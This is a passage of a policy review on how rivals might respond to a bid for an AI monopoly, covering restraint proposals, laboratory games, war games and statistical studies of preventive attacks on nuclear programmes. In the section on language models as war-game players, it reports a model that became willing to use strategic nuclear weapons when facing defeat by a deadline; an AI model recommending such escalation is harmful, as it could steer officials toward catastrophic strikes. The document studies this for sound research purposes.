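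The leader could limit its weapons instead. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described "active shields", weapons designed to be hard to use for offence. Patell and Guest consider a version that fires only after an enemy has attacked. To reassure rivals, such weapons would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, and both sides would have reasons to look for ways to fool them. A missile that disables itself on entering a particular country's airspace would be simpler, because it would only have to detect its location, not determine who started the war.

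A further proposal, automatic degradation, would lock or destroy important American assets if the United States struck first. For instance, a system that detected an American attack might cut the power to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent, because United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted otherwise. But an adversary that could forge evidence of an American attack could use automatic degradation to disable American defences. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they are not sure that it should.

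### Why partial reassurance might be enough

The case for restraint is weakest when the rival is certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. Patell and Guest think their measures would probably not fully reassure such a rival. But a real government would have doubts, and each doubt would reduce how much reassurance it needs from the leader's promise.

In the bargaining example, the rival attacked if it saw more than about a 26 percent chance of ending up at the leader's mercy. Suppose a restrained leader would be no worse for the rival than a failed project. A rival certain that the leader would gain a decisive advantage would hold back only if it thought restraint was at least 74 percent likely. If the rival instead saw a 60 percent chance that such an advantage was possible, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would gain it if it was, the rival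 would hold back if it thought restraint was at least 28 percent likely.

The leader's advantage might also be temporary. If the rival expected to return to even terms after two periods of domination, it would value waiting at about 3.2 and attacking at 3. It would wait even if the leader took the whole prize in the meantime, as long as it expected to survive. The promise would have to last only two periods, but the leader would also have to let the rival catch up instead of attacking to preserve its monopoly.

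If the leader's systems began to improve themselves, doubts about whether a decisive advantage is possible or close could also disappear quickly. The leader's promise of restraint would then matter most at the same time as it was becoming hardest to punish the leader for breaking it.

### What the alternatives ask the leader to give up

Mazarr wants the United States and China to formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, whereas Patell and Guest would restrict what the leader does with its own AI. He thinks the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. His strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, therefore adds better intelligence about foreign AI programmes, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and protection for AI facilities and society as a whole. In his view, the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could escape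 retaliation, and he wants to preserve that condition during the transition to superintelligence.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies more on preparation than on promises. They argue that an all-out race to AGI is itself a serious danger to the United States, and that the country should make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the technology takes. The strategy aims to avoid a disaster along the way and keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

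*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review of the strategy, questions whether the strategy would be as cheap as Frelinger and Mueller suggest, since extra data centres and defences could take money and engineers away from AI development. The review adds that resilience might only postpone defeat if a rival's AI were improving itself very quickly, and that Beijing might see hardened data centres as preparation for a breakout. A promise about how the leader would use its AI could ease Beijing's suspicion, if Beijing believed it.

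| Proposal | What the leader gives up | Is it still making a monopoly bid? |
|---|---|---|
| Patell and Guest | Using AI to threaten a rival's survival and, in the strongest versions, full control of some chips or weapons | It can be |
| Mazarr | Attacking a rival's AI projects and seeking a decisive lead | No |
| Frelinger and Mueller | Putting speed ahead of everything else | Not by design, but it could still end up with a monopoly |

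A leader that follows Patell and Guest could still gain exclusive control of the strongest AI, but it would have trouble keeping that control because another great power might keep building its own AI and the leader would have promised not to threaten that power's survival. Restraint would make Aschenbrenner's offer of noninterference more believable but his nonproliferation regime harder to enforce against a country that refused to join or later left. The leader might gain some time for safety work, but it could not count on the monopoly to end the race.

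Other plans would have the leader give up more than these, or less. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. A leader that accepted this would give up its lead as well as the right to exploit it. RAND's later "Freedom of Action" strategy, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, would keep American options open but still aims to "secure U.S. geopolitical advantage". A rival could easily take that as a monopoly bid.

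### Whether reassurance concedes too much

Patell and Guest argue that restraint is meant to benefit the United States, in response to people who would object to any strategy that makes concessions to adversaries. A preventive war with a country of similar strength would be extremely harmful to the United States even if it won. Restraint makes sense if keeping the ability to trample others is not worth the added risk of such a war. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to maximize its chance of winning a nuclear war.

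This is a good answer for the less demanding measures, because a government that has no wish to destroy China loses little by saying so or by making it harder for a future president to try. It is less convincing for escrow or active shields, which could weaken the country's defences or put valuable assets beyond its control. Those sacrifices are worthwhile only if preventive war is fairly likely, and Burdette and Demelash think it is not. But a rival frightened enough to make war likely would also be the hardest to reassure.

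Reassurance could also invite further demands. Once the United States had shown that it could bind itself on questions of survival, a rival might threaten it to get commitments on other matters. Patell and Guest want to limit the commitments to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty, but they leave open how to do this. Deciding which demands are reasonable would be especially hard in the case of Taiwan, which Beijing regards as a question of its own sovereignty.

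## Laboratory experiments and war games

People under threat may not behave as the models assume. To find out how people do behave, economists and psychologists pay volunteers to play simple games in which players can harm each other, and policy researchers put officials and experts through imagined crises. A laboratory game can isolate one step in the argument about monopoly bids, such as the fear of surprise attack, but it leaves out AI. War games include AI, but they also involve so many other factors that it is hard to tell what caused the result.

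### Attacking out of fear

Schelling argued that fully rational players who know the same facts will not frighten each other into a fight that neither wants. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) tested whether ordinary people would. Simunovic's thesis on the same experiment, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, gives the rules. Two strangers each see a red button on a computer screen for a limited time. If neither presses it, both receive the highest possible payoff. A player who presses it loses some of that payoff, while the other player loses more and can no longer press. They play only once, so neither has a reputation to build or an earlier attack to avenge.

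Neither player can make money by attacking, and both can see this. A significant proportion of the participants pressed the button anyway. They attacked members of their own group as often as members of another, but the researchers had formed these groups on trivial grounds, and much more divides nations. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), a follow-up with 176 participants, confirmed that people attacked out of fear rather than spite.

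Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, extended the same situation over many rounds. Two players build up earnings, and in any round one can "deactivate" the other, who then loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and cannot retaliate. They ran four versions to separate spite, the fear of spite and trust. They found a strong fear of spite but no pure spite, and in some conditions up to 80 percent of players deactivated the other. Players who came to trust each other were much less hostile.

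Fearon doubted that two states which both preferred peace would fail to keep it, but the people in these games failed quite often. However, the victim of a strike in the games could not retaliate, so striking first protected the attacker. Two countries with secure nuclear forces could both retaliate. The results are therefore more relevant to situations in which an attacker expects to avoid retaliation, such as covert sabotage, or a disarming strike if AI ever made one possible.

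### What a lead does to the race and to the peace

A later experiment added an arms race. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia. In each of 12 rounds, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could spend AU$1 on a rocket. A player could also strike for AU$1.50, with one last chance in a thirteenth round. A strike by the player with more rockets wiped out the other's past earnings and 90 percent of future ones. A player who struck with fewer rockets destroyed only themselves, and if both had the same number, both were destroyed. Players who cared only about money would never buy a rocket or strike, because both cost money and brought in none.

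The researchers ran four versions of the game:

| Version | Pairs | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spent on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level start, rockets visible | 29 | 13 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| Level start, rockets hidden | 29 | 3 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 21 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
| The same head start, with trade | 26 | 7 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

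Players could buy only whole rockets, so a head start of half a rocket meant they could never be level. Compared with a level start, the head start cut spending on rockets by two thirds but raised the share of pairs in which someone struck from 45 to 70 percent. (The increase in strikes is only just statistically significant.) Spending fell partly because early strikes ended the race, but players also spent much less in the pairs that stayed at peace, AU$3.17 compared with AU$10.38 after a level start. The discouragement effect therefore seems to have slowed the race, as advocates of a large lead would expect, but an attack became more likely.

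The player with the head start made 17 of the 21 strikes, nine of them in the first round, even though the leader could more cheaply have bought one rocket and watched whether the other player armed. In the remaining four pairs, the leader did nothing in the first round, and the laggard overtook and struck. This fits Burdette and Demelash's judgement that a power trying to keep a monopoly is more likely to attack than one trying to prevent it. But the rules partly guarantee that result, because a player who is behind cannot strike successfully, so the game cannot show whether a laggard would attack a project before it was finished.

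Most strikes happened when the lead was small. In 15 of the 21 strikes, the players were only half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs had a gap of at least one and a half. An advocate of a monopoly bid could fairly cite this as evidence that a wide enough lead brings peace, but with two qualifications. First, nine leaders struck in the first round, when no gap could be wide, so timing explains some of the pattern. Second, in three of the seven peaceful pairs with a wide gap, the laggard never bought a rocket. Those laggards accepted that the other player could ruin them at any moment, which a great power might not accept.

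Players who started level could also keep the peace, though at high expense, by both buying a rocket in every round. This happened in 12 of the 29 pairs, and neither player ever struck. In the other 17 pairs, one player pulled ahead, and in 13 of them the player who was ahead struck, usually at the first opportunity. These results give some support to Mazarr's view that the transition to superintelligence will be safest if neither side can escape retaliation.

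Hiding the rockets made strikes rare. In 16 pairs one player was ahead at some point without knowing it, and all of them stayed at peace. Players held back because a strike against an equal or stronger opponent would have destroyed them. A rival that suspects a secret AI project, and thinks it can sabotage the project at little risk to itself, doesn't have that reason to hold back, so the result doesn't show that secret AI projects are safer than open ones.

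Trade also reduced strikes. In the last version, the players bargained over AU$7 in every round. If they agreed on how to split it, they received their shares instead of their lottery earnings, and a strike ended the bargaining for good. The share of pairs in which someone struck fell from 70 to 27 percent, although spending on rockets hardly changed. In the pairs that stayed at peace, 89 percent of the deals were equal splits, and the player with the head start did not get significantly more. Fearon assumes in his model that a stronger side will use its leverage to get better terms. These students mostly did not, perhaps because an even split seemed fair. If governments behaved the same way, rivals would have less to fear from falling behind, but the experiment provides no evidence that they would.

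### Fighting before the balance shifts

Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) turned Fearon's model of preventive war into a laboratory game. Unlike the two games described so far, it includes the commitment problem, because players have to worry about the terms of a future bargain. Player A offers player B a share of a resource worth $1. If B refuses, a lottery gives the whole resource to one of them for the rest of the game, and each pays 20 cents. A's chance of winning the lottery is 30 percent in the first period and 70 percent from the second period on, so B is the declining power.

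Tingley varied how long the game was likely to last. In one treatment, each period had a 70 percent chance of leading to another, and in the other a 30 percent chance. Each treatment had 36 participants. In theory, B should refuse any first offer if

d × p₂ − p₁ > c × (1 − d)²

where d is the chance of another period, p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, and c is the cost of fighting. In the long game, the left side is 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.19 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018, so B should fight. In the short game, the left side is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.3 = −0.09, so B should accept a good enough offer, which works out at 73 cents or more.

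Once the participants had some practice, they refused 63 percent of first offers in the long game and 51 percent in the short one. The theory predicts that they would always refuse in the long game and never in the short one, so the difference is in the predicted direction but much smaller, and the statistical evidence for it is weak (p = 0.08). Many refusals in the short game probably reflect poor offers, since A offered 63 cents on average. Among offers of at least half the resource, the refusal rates were 61 percent in the long game and 45 percent in the short one, a clearer difference.

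Tingley's result suggests that a long future makes cooperation harder when one side is about to become permanently stronger, because the weaker side will have to live with bad terms for longer. Political scientists often expect cooperation to be easier between states that will deal with each other for a long time. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) used a different model and also found that people chose risky conflict more often as the future became more important. A government that plans decades ahead may therefore be more alarmed by a monopoly bid than one that thinks only about the next election.

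In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), Kai Quek compared the commitment problem with private information as causes of conflict. The commitment problem sharply increased the number of conflicts, but adding private information made no significant difference when power was about to shift. If governments behave like the people in Quek's laboratory, the leader in an AI race would gain little by telling its rival more about the project and would do better to make its promises hard to break.

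Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, tested several remedies for preventive war in a two-stage game. The rising power makes an offer at each stage, and the declining power can fight at either one. Between the stages, the rising power's chance of winning a war increases. Wars were less common when this increase was smaller and when the rising power could bind itself to a later offer. High costs of fighting almost eliminated wars in some conditions, depending on the rising power's first offer. All three results agree with the bargaining example. Players also fought less when they could talk to each other, which is harder to explain if words alone cannot bind anyone. Talking may work through trust or a sense of obligation, but it is uncertain how much of either would exist between hostile governments.

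Repeated interaction reduced wars in this experiment, which seems to contradict Tingley, but the two findings may be compatible. Players who expect to bargain with the same partner again have a reason to build a reputation for keeping their word. That reason disappears when a player expects a single, permanent loss of strength, because there would be no second bargain. A successful monopoly bid would cause that kind of loss.

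A government that wanted to attack would also have to consider its public. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks used survey experiments in the United States and Britain to test whether people would support a military strike against a country developing nuclear weapons, and varied whether that country was a democracy. Respondents were noticeably less willing to strike a democracy than an otherwise identical autocracy, mainly because they felt less threatened by it and had stronger moral objections to attacking it. They did not expect the attack to have worse consequences for their own country or to be less likely to succeed. This suggests that American voters might tolerate a strike on a Chinese AI project more readily than one on a democracy's, if they saw AI as comparable to a nuclear weapon. The experiments provide no evidence about how the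 Chinese public or leadership would see an American project.

### Students, small sums and single decisions

Participants in the rocket game earned AU$31.50 on average for about an hour's work. The game can still be a useful test despite the low stakes, because the theories depend on how large the payoffs are relative to each other. But it is hard to say in which direction the low stakes bias the results. Participants might press a red button out of boredom or curiosity, which a president would not do, but a president also has far more to fear than losing a small sum of money.

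Some strikes were not strategic. One of the three people who struck when the rockets were hidden said afterwards that it was a mistake. Three others waited to strike until the last round of the version with visible rockets, when a strike could no longer protect anything. Governments have advisers and procedures that should catch such errors, although the same procedures can also produce errors. Tingley leaves open whether results from students apply to political leaders.

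Tingley's participants also played the game many times with different partners, and their choices moved closer to the theory as they learned. A government facing a bid for superintelligence would have no earlier rounds to learn from, so its first decision might resemble those of beginners, whose choices differed less between the long game and the short one.

The strike rates in these games do not carry over to the real world. The share of players or pairs involved in a strike ranges from 10 to 80 percent, depending on rules the researchers chose. The direction of an effect is more likely to hold than its size. Several experiments by different teams, using different rules, found that some people attack out of fear alone and that bargains fail more often when one side is going to lose power.

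### War games about AI

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are the largest published series on AGI. Rich Girven of RAND reported that it had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours. Each run lasts two hours, which implies around 13 players at a time. The players are policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. A simulated national security adviser leads them through a crisis, and they recommend what the US president should do.

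*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of Two Moonshots, the first of these scenarios that RAND reported on. The players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it says amounts to AGI, and it asks the government for direct support. The scenario tests how the country in the lead responds when its rival makes an open bid.

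The players' responses depended on their existing beliefs. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they took options that could destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

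This is what we would expect from Clark's observation about policymakers, since the people most convinced of AGI's power are also the most willing to take risks to control it. But the organisers did not randomly assign belief in a first-mover advantage. People who hold that belief may also be more hawkish about China in general, which could explain their recommendations. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such an advantage would last. If the players were typical of real officials, an intelligence estimate on that question could strongly influence whether officials choose restraint or confrontation.

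Every scenario also partly determines its own outcome. Two Moonshots begins with a Chinese crash programme that has a price and a deadline. The players questioned whether the timetable was realistic, but they could hardly conclude that China was not racing. According to Mazarr, however, most accounts of official Chinese thinking in 2026 described a gradual competition. In one version of the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, the player for China starts out regarding American dominance in AI as unacceptable. If that player then obstructs the American project, the outcome mostly reflects the player's instructions.

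Intelligence Rising, a board game about the race to advanced AI, typically has four rival teams, which represent technology companies and governments such as China and the United States. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that, according to the game's developers, the companies generally fell into a race. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes turned to military action to stop the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI", and the developers said they had grown more concerned about this over time. Disruptions to the supply of computer chips slowed AI development in the games but did not stop it, and they made relations less stable.

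This is the most direct evidence from any game that a rival might attack rather than lose, but it is weak. The conclusions are the impressions of the people who run the game, and "sometimes" could mean one game in three or one in thirty. The game is designed to create race-like conditions, so it cannot show that a race would start on its own. Players may also attack because it is exciting, or because they are losing and the game is nearly over. The developers stress that outcomes vary widely between games.

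The small number of runs makes rates hard to estimate even in a well-designed exercise. If none of six runs ended in a recommendation to attack, the true rate could still be as high as 39 percent at 95 percent confidence. Girven describes the goal of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", and the exercises are probably more useful for finding out which questions officials would struggle with than for estimating what officials would do.

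### Who plays the rival

The players in RAND's AGI exercises advise an American president, whereas the transition problem mostly concerns what other governments would do. RAND has since taken a similar format to Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. These sessions widen the range of nationalities, but all three countries are American allies, and the exercises dealt with AI misuse, not a race between great powers.

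When Americans play China, they supply their own ideas about how Beijing thinks. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls a closed-door crisis simulation that he helped to organise, with a team of Americans and a team of Chinese participants. The American team believed that its moves signalled restraint, but the Chinese team took them for preparations for combat. An all-American game could easily have missed this misunderstanding, because the people playing China would have recognised the signal. This was only one exercise, and the crisis was not about AI, but it is directly relevant to proposals for reassurance like those of Patell and Guest, which work only if the rival reads a signal as the leader intended.

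### Language models as players

Researchers could get more runs by replacing the human players with language models, since they can then repeat a simulated crisis hundreds of times and change one condition at a time. League and Dawson, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, favour this kind of "analytic" war game, which controls its variables and runs often enough to test a hypothesis statistically. They describe two games in which AI players found ways to avoid escalation. They also argue that researchers first need to calibrate both the AI players and the games.

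Without calibration, many runs mainly measure one model's habits precisely, and small changes in the scenario can change those habits. In simulated nuclear crises, one model was passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. That looks like the logic of preventive war. But the model had no country to lose, and its training text probably included a lot of writing about nuclear strategy, so its behavior may have reproduced the theory instead of testing it.

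War games that include AI models can help show whether to trust the models' advice. League and Dawson want AI systems in war games partly because armed forces are starting to use them in real planning. A government that asked a model for advice during an AI crisis would need to know whether mentioning a deadline could turn a cautious answer into a recommendation to strike.

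## Statistical studies of lopsided power, arms races and preventive attack

Political scientists have used records of two centuries of wars, threats and alliances to study how often real governments fight when power is about to shift. Laboratory games and simulated crises cannot show this. The records contain no bid for an AI monopoly, but they include many states with commanding leads, some that were about to gain such a lead, and about ten whose nuclear programmes other governments attacked or seriously considered attacking.

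### Pairs of states, year by year

The usual unit of analysis is the dyad-year, which is one pair of states in one year. Britain and Germany, for example, count as one observation in 1913 and another in 1914. *Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online course on the statistics of conflict, builds a dyad-year dataset from every pair of states in the world. Researchers then check whether wars or lesser military disputes begin more often in some kinds of pair than in others.

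A world of 190 states has 17,955 pairs of states. Counting each pair once a year gives hundreds of thousands of observations over a few decades, nearly all of them peaceful. Suppose a war begins in one of every 10,000 observations. A factor that tripled this risk would be a striking finding, yet a pair with that factor would still have a 99.97 percent chance of avoiding war that year. Most pairs also have nothing to fight about and no means of reaching each other. The recorded cases of war are also not independent, because a single world war can account for dozens of them.

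Measuring power is harder than counting wars. Many studies use an index that combines population, urban population, energy use, iron and steel production, military spending and the number of soldiers. This index has ranked China above the United States since the 1990s. A lead in AI would not affect the index until it changed one of those six quantities, which could be well after a rival noticed the lead.

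### Are lopsided pairs more peaceful?

On the whole, pairs of states with unequal power have been less prone to war than evenly matched pairs. D. Scott Bennett and Allan Stam found this in *The Behavioral Origins of War* (2004), which tested many theories of war against the same data. Research on power transitions has found a similar pattern. *The War Ledger* (1980), by A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler, examined pairs of the strongest powers between 1860 and 1975 over periods of about 20 years, which gave 20 observations. In ten of these, the two sides were about equal and one was overtaking the other, and major war broke out in five. It broke out in none of the other ten, where the sides were either unequal or equal without any overtaking.

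A split this clean would occur by chance only about 3 percent of the time if the 20 cases were independent, but they are not, since the world wars account for more than one of the five. Still, the pattern matches the deterrence model's prediction, and an advocate of a large American lead can fairly cite it.

But most lopsided pairs have been lopsided for a long time. Their record shows that a settled hierarchy tends to be peaceful, but it provides very little evidence about how the hierarchy came to be settled. The United States and Mexico have not fought a war for about a century, but the imbalance between them arose partly from the war of 1846–48, in which Mexico lost around half its territory. The weaker side in a pair may also have made large concessions long ago, which a dataset of wars would count as peace.

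A monopoly bid would begin with two powers fairly close in strength, and the leader would then deliberately and quickly pull away while the challenger could still fight. *The War Ledger* has no category for this, since its overtaking cases involve a challenger catching up with a leader. The relative peace between unequal powers is therefore evidence only about the position that a successful bidder would reach.

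### Do expected shifts in power lead to war?

*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) studies shifts in power more directly. Governments decide on preventive war based on what they expect to happen, which no dataset records, so Bell and Johnson built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power. They used the forecasts to estimate each state's future chance of winning a war against each other state. They found that the higher a state's future chance of defeating another state, the more likely that other state was to start a war against it. This is evidence of the commitment problem outside the laboratory, and it is the strongest statistical support for the claim that a rising power attracts attacks.

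*Commitment Problems* uses a simpler test of whether disputes are more common before the balance of power changes. But the fighting may itself cause the change. A state that loses a war usually becomes weaker, so a researcher who sees only the dates could conclude that its coming decline caused the war. Bell and Johnson reduce this problem by forecasting power from earlier data. However, their forecasts can only extend trends already in that data, and superintelligence would break from those trends.

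The size of a shift in power and its likelihood may affect the risk of war in opposite ways. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) presents a formal model in which the most dangerous shifts are extreme and relatively improbable. An attempt to build superintelligence looks much like that to anyone who doubts it will succeed. However, the paper tests a different prediction of the model, that higher interest rates on government debt make war more likely, and finds support for it in data on pairs of major powers from 1816 to 1992. Nobody has enough cases of extreme, improbable shifts to test the first prediction statistically.

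The statistics may also understate the danger. If the threat of war deters visible bids, as Debs and Monteiro argue, the most provocative bids never appear in the data, which include only those that rivals could tolerate or failed to see. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, an earlier version of their argument, concludes that the better preventive war works, the more often it will hit states that are not arming, because states that fear it will mostly have given up arming already. If AI projects became easy to sabotage reliably, the victims might include many ordinary commercial projects that a nervous rival had misjudged.

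### Who allies against a leader

A rival can also seek allies. European states have often formed coalitions against a power that threatened to dominate the continent, as they did against Napoleon. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, Levy and Thompson (2007) found that great powers did this systematically only when the leading land power came close to hegemony.

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined coalitions over five centuries and found that the pattern reversed at sea, where greater concentrations of naval and global economic power went with fewer and smaller alliances against the leader. More states allied with the leading sea power than against it. Levy and Thompson's explanation is that a sea power is mostly interested in access to markets, while a neighbor with a strong army can take a country's land. They regard the absence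 of a coalition against the United States after the Cold War as normal for a sea power.

An AI leader could resemble either a sea power or a land power. A country whose companies sell access to their models all over the world partly resembles nineteenth-century Britain, and many states would probably rather be its customers than its opponents. But an exclusive project withholds access and, if it succeeds, could threaten another state's survival from any distance. Levy and Thompson's reasoning suggests that governments would respond to such a project more as Europe responded to Napoleon. The analogy can't settle how they would respond, though, because it depends on which features of sea power made it less alarming to other states.

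Parent and Rosato (2015) found in *Balancing in Neorealism* that over the past two centuries, great powers usually avoided alliances against each other but consistently armed and copied their rivals' military advances. A leader seeking an AI monopoly can therefore face no opposing coalition and still see its lead shrink, because each rival has been building its own version of the technology.

### Do arms races come before wars?

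In a 1979 study, Michael Wallace checked whether an arms race had preceded each of 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 (82 percent) escalated to war, compared with three of the other 71 (4 percent).

Critics, among them Erich Weede and Paul Diehl, objected that Wallace had split each world war into many separate disputes between pairs of countries, so two wars supplied much of his evidence. His index could also count a dispute as an arms race when only one side was arming quickly. When Diehl merged the related disputes and required both sides to be arming, most of the relationship between arms races and war disappeared.

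Wallace had started with disputes and looked for arms races that preceded them. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison instead identified arms races between established rivals, including races that no dispute followed. They found that races made both disputes and wars more likely. Because every pair in the sample was already hostile, mutual hostility alone cannot easily explain the result, although rivals that race may still be more hostile than those that do not.

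So Wallace seems to have been right about the direction of the effect but to have greatly overestimated its size. However, the historical studies cover only military build-ups, whereas much AI spending is commercial.

### Does nuclear superiority win crises?

A state with a decisive weapon might get its way without fighting because others know how a fight would end. The closest thing to a test of this is the record of nuclear-armed states in crises, and researchers disagree about what it shows. Kroenig argues that nuclear superiority, meaning a larger arsenal than the opponent's, gives a state an advantage. As the Carnegie Endowment (2023) explains the reasoning, the weaker state would fare worse in a nuclear war and so has more reason to back down. In a 2013 study of crises between nuclear-armed states, Kroenig found that the side with more weapons was more likely to achieve its aims.

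Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, reach the opposite conclusion with different data. They object that about 85 percent of the entries in the crisis database behind many such studies contain no coercive threat. In the 1964 Congo hostage crisis, for example, Belgian paratroopers used American aircraft to rescue civilians, and the Soviet Union complained. The database records this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither country had tried to coerce the other.

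Their own dataset holds 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force. Several states sometimes made a demand together, so the episodes yield 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. A threat counts as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force.

| Share of threats that succeeded | Nuclear advantage | No nuclear advantage |
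|---|---|---|
| Challenger has nuclear weapons, whatever the target has | 20% | 32% |
| Challenger has them and the target does not | 16% | 33% |
| First comparison, with other factors held constant | 29% | 41% |

The gap in the third row is not statistically significant, so Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude that nuclear weapons neither helped nor hurt coercion. Nuclear-armed challengers were also about as likely as others to make a show of force, doing so in 78 percent of cases compared with 74 percent.

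Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear powers simply make harder demands, and found that 51 percent of nuclear challengers' demands concerned territory or leadership, against 72 percent for other challengers. Some of the failures were over small demands. The United States could not get North Korea to release the spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968, or Iran to release the US embassy hostages in 1979. The result also held in a model that estimates who makes threats together with whether the threats work.

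Kroenig's result has held up less well under re-analysis. Higgins and colleagues, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, found that it depended heavily on how he coded his variables and which statistical model he chose. They saw too little evidence to link superiority with success.

*The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. Superiority is associated with victory when the two arsenals are similar in size, but gives no advantage when one side is vastly stronger. The paper suggests that a vastly weaker state usually gives in before a crisis begins, unless giving in would also threaten its existence. The lopsided crises that do occur therefore involve unusually determined opponents. A bid for an AI monopoly could easily create such opponents. A leader with a huge advantage might then win many quiet concessions on ordinary matters but fail to get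 the one it wants most, an end to the rival's own AI development.

The American monopoly on the bomb gives some support to this view. During that monopoly, the Soviet Union continued its own nuclear project and, in 1948, blockaded Berlin. But AI might be a better instrument of coercion than the bomb. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are good for punishing an enemy but poor for seizing a disputed city or province, because an attack can destroy it. If an AI-equipped army could seize territory or disable a government with few casualties, its threats would be easier to believe.

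### Attacks on nuclear programmes

No government has openly bombed another's AI project to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage. Nuclear programmes are the closest parallel, because they too could bring a sudden gain in power, take years to complete and depend on large, expensive facilities. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) was the first large statistical study of when states attack nuclear programmes or seriously consider doing so. Sixteen attacks took place between 1942 and 2007, most of them during wars already under way.

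Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes the individual cases up to 2012. With the 2025 attacks on Iran added, the record for states that had not yet acquired nuclear weapons is:

| Target | Attacked by | Seriously considered by, but not attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The Allies, in occupied Norway (1942–44) | |
| Iraq | Iran (1980), Israel (1981), the United States (1991, 1993, and 1998 with Britain) | |
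| Iran | Iraq (from 1984), Israel and the United States (2025) | |
| Syria | Israel (2007) | |
| China | | The United States (early 1960s) |
| Israel | | Egypt (1967) |
| South Africa | | The Soviet Union (1970s) |
| Pakistan | | India (1982, 1984, 1986–87) |
| India | | Pakistan (1984) |
| North Korea | | South Korea (1991), the United States (1994) |

None of the four states in the upper half, which were all attacked, has built a bomb, while all six in the lower half eventually did. Bombing doesn't account for all of this difference. Germany lost the war, Iraq restarted its efforts in secret after 1981, and the states that escaped attack were often harder targets or had stronger friends. Several of the successful bids in the lower half also came close to provoking a war. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. Under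 Kennedy, American officials discussed using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities or sending in Taiwanese saboteurs.

Attackers differed from other states mainly in their fear of the target. In their 2009 working paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to strike if they thought the other side might use the bomb or become more aggressive once it had one. They found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or foreign condemnation held attackers back. Every attack on a state without nuclear weapons was against an undemocratic one, and a history of violent conflict was a strong predictor of attack. The 2010 article estimates a coefficient of 2.845 for past conflict, with a standard error of 1.006 and thus a 95 percent interval from about 0.9 to 4.8. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. With so few attacks, one or two different decisions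 could change such estimates a good deal.

Individual decisions also don't fit the statistics perfectly. Fuhrmann reports that the military consequences helped dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and that Indian leaders feared international condemnation. Such concerns may have mattered in particular cases, but too inconsistently to be detected in a small dataset.

Events in Iran have since tested the theory. In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, judged an attack less likely than press coverage suggested. Israel had made the only two peacetime strikes in their count, against Iraq and Syria. It had fought both countries in earlier wars but had never fought Iran directly. Iran had also spread its programme over many sites, some perhaps unknown, whereas Iraq and Syria had each relied on one main facility. Israel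 nevertheless attacked Iran on the night of 12 June 2025. Its targets included nuclear facilities, military commanders and scientists, according to The Loop's *How can we protect nuclear facilities?* The United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites later that month.

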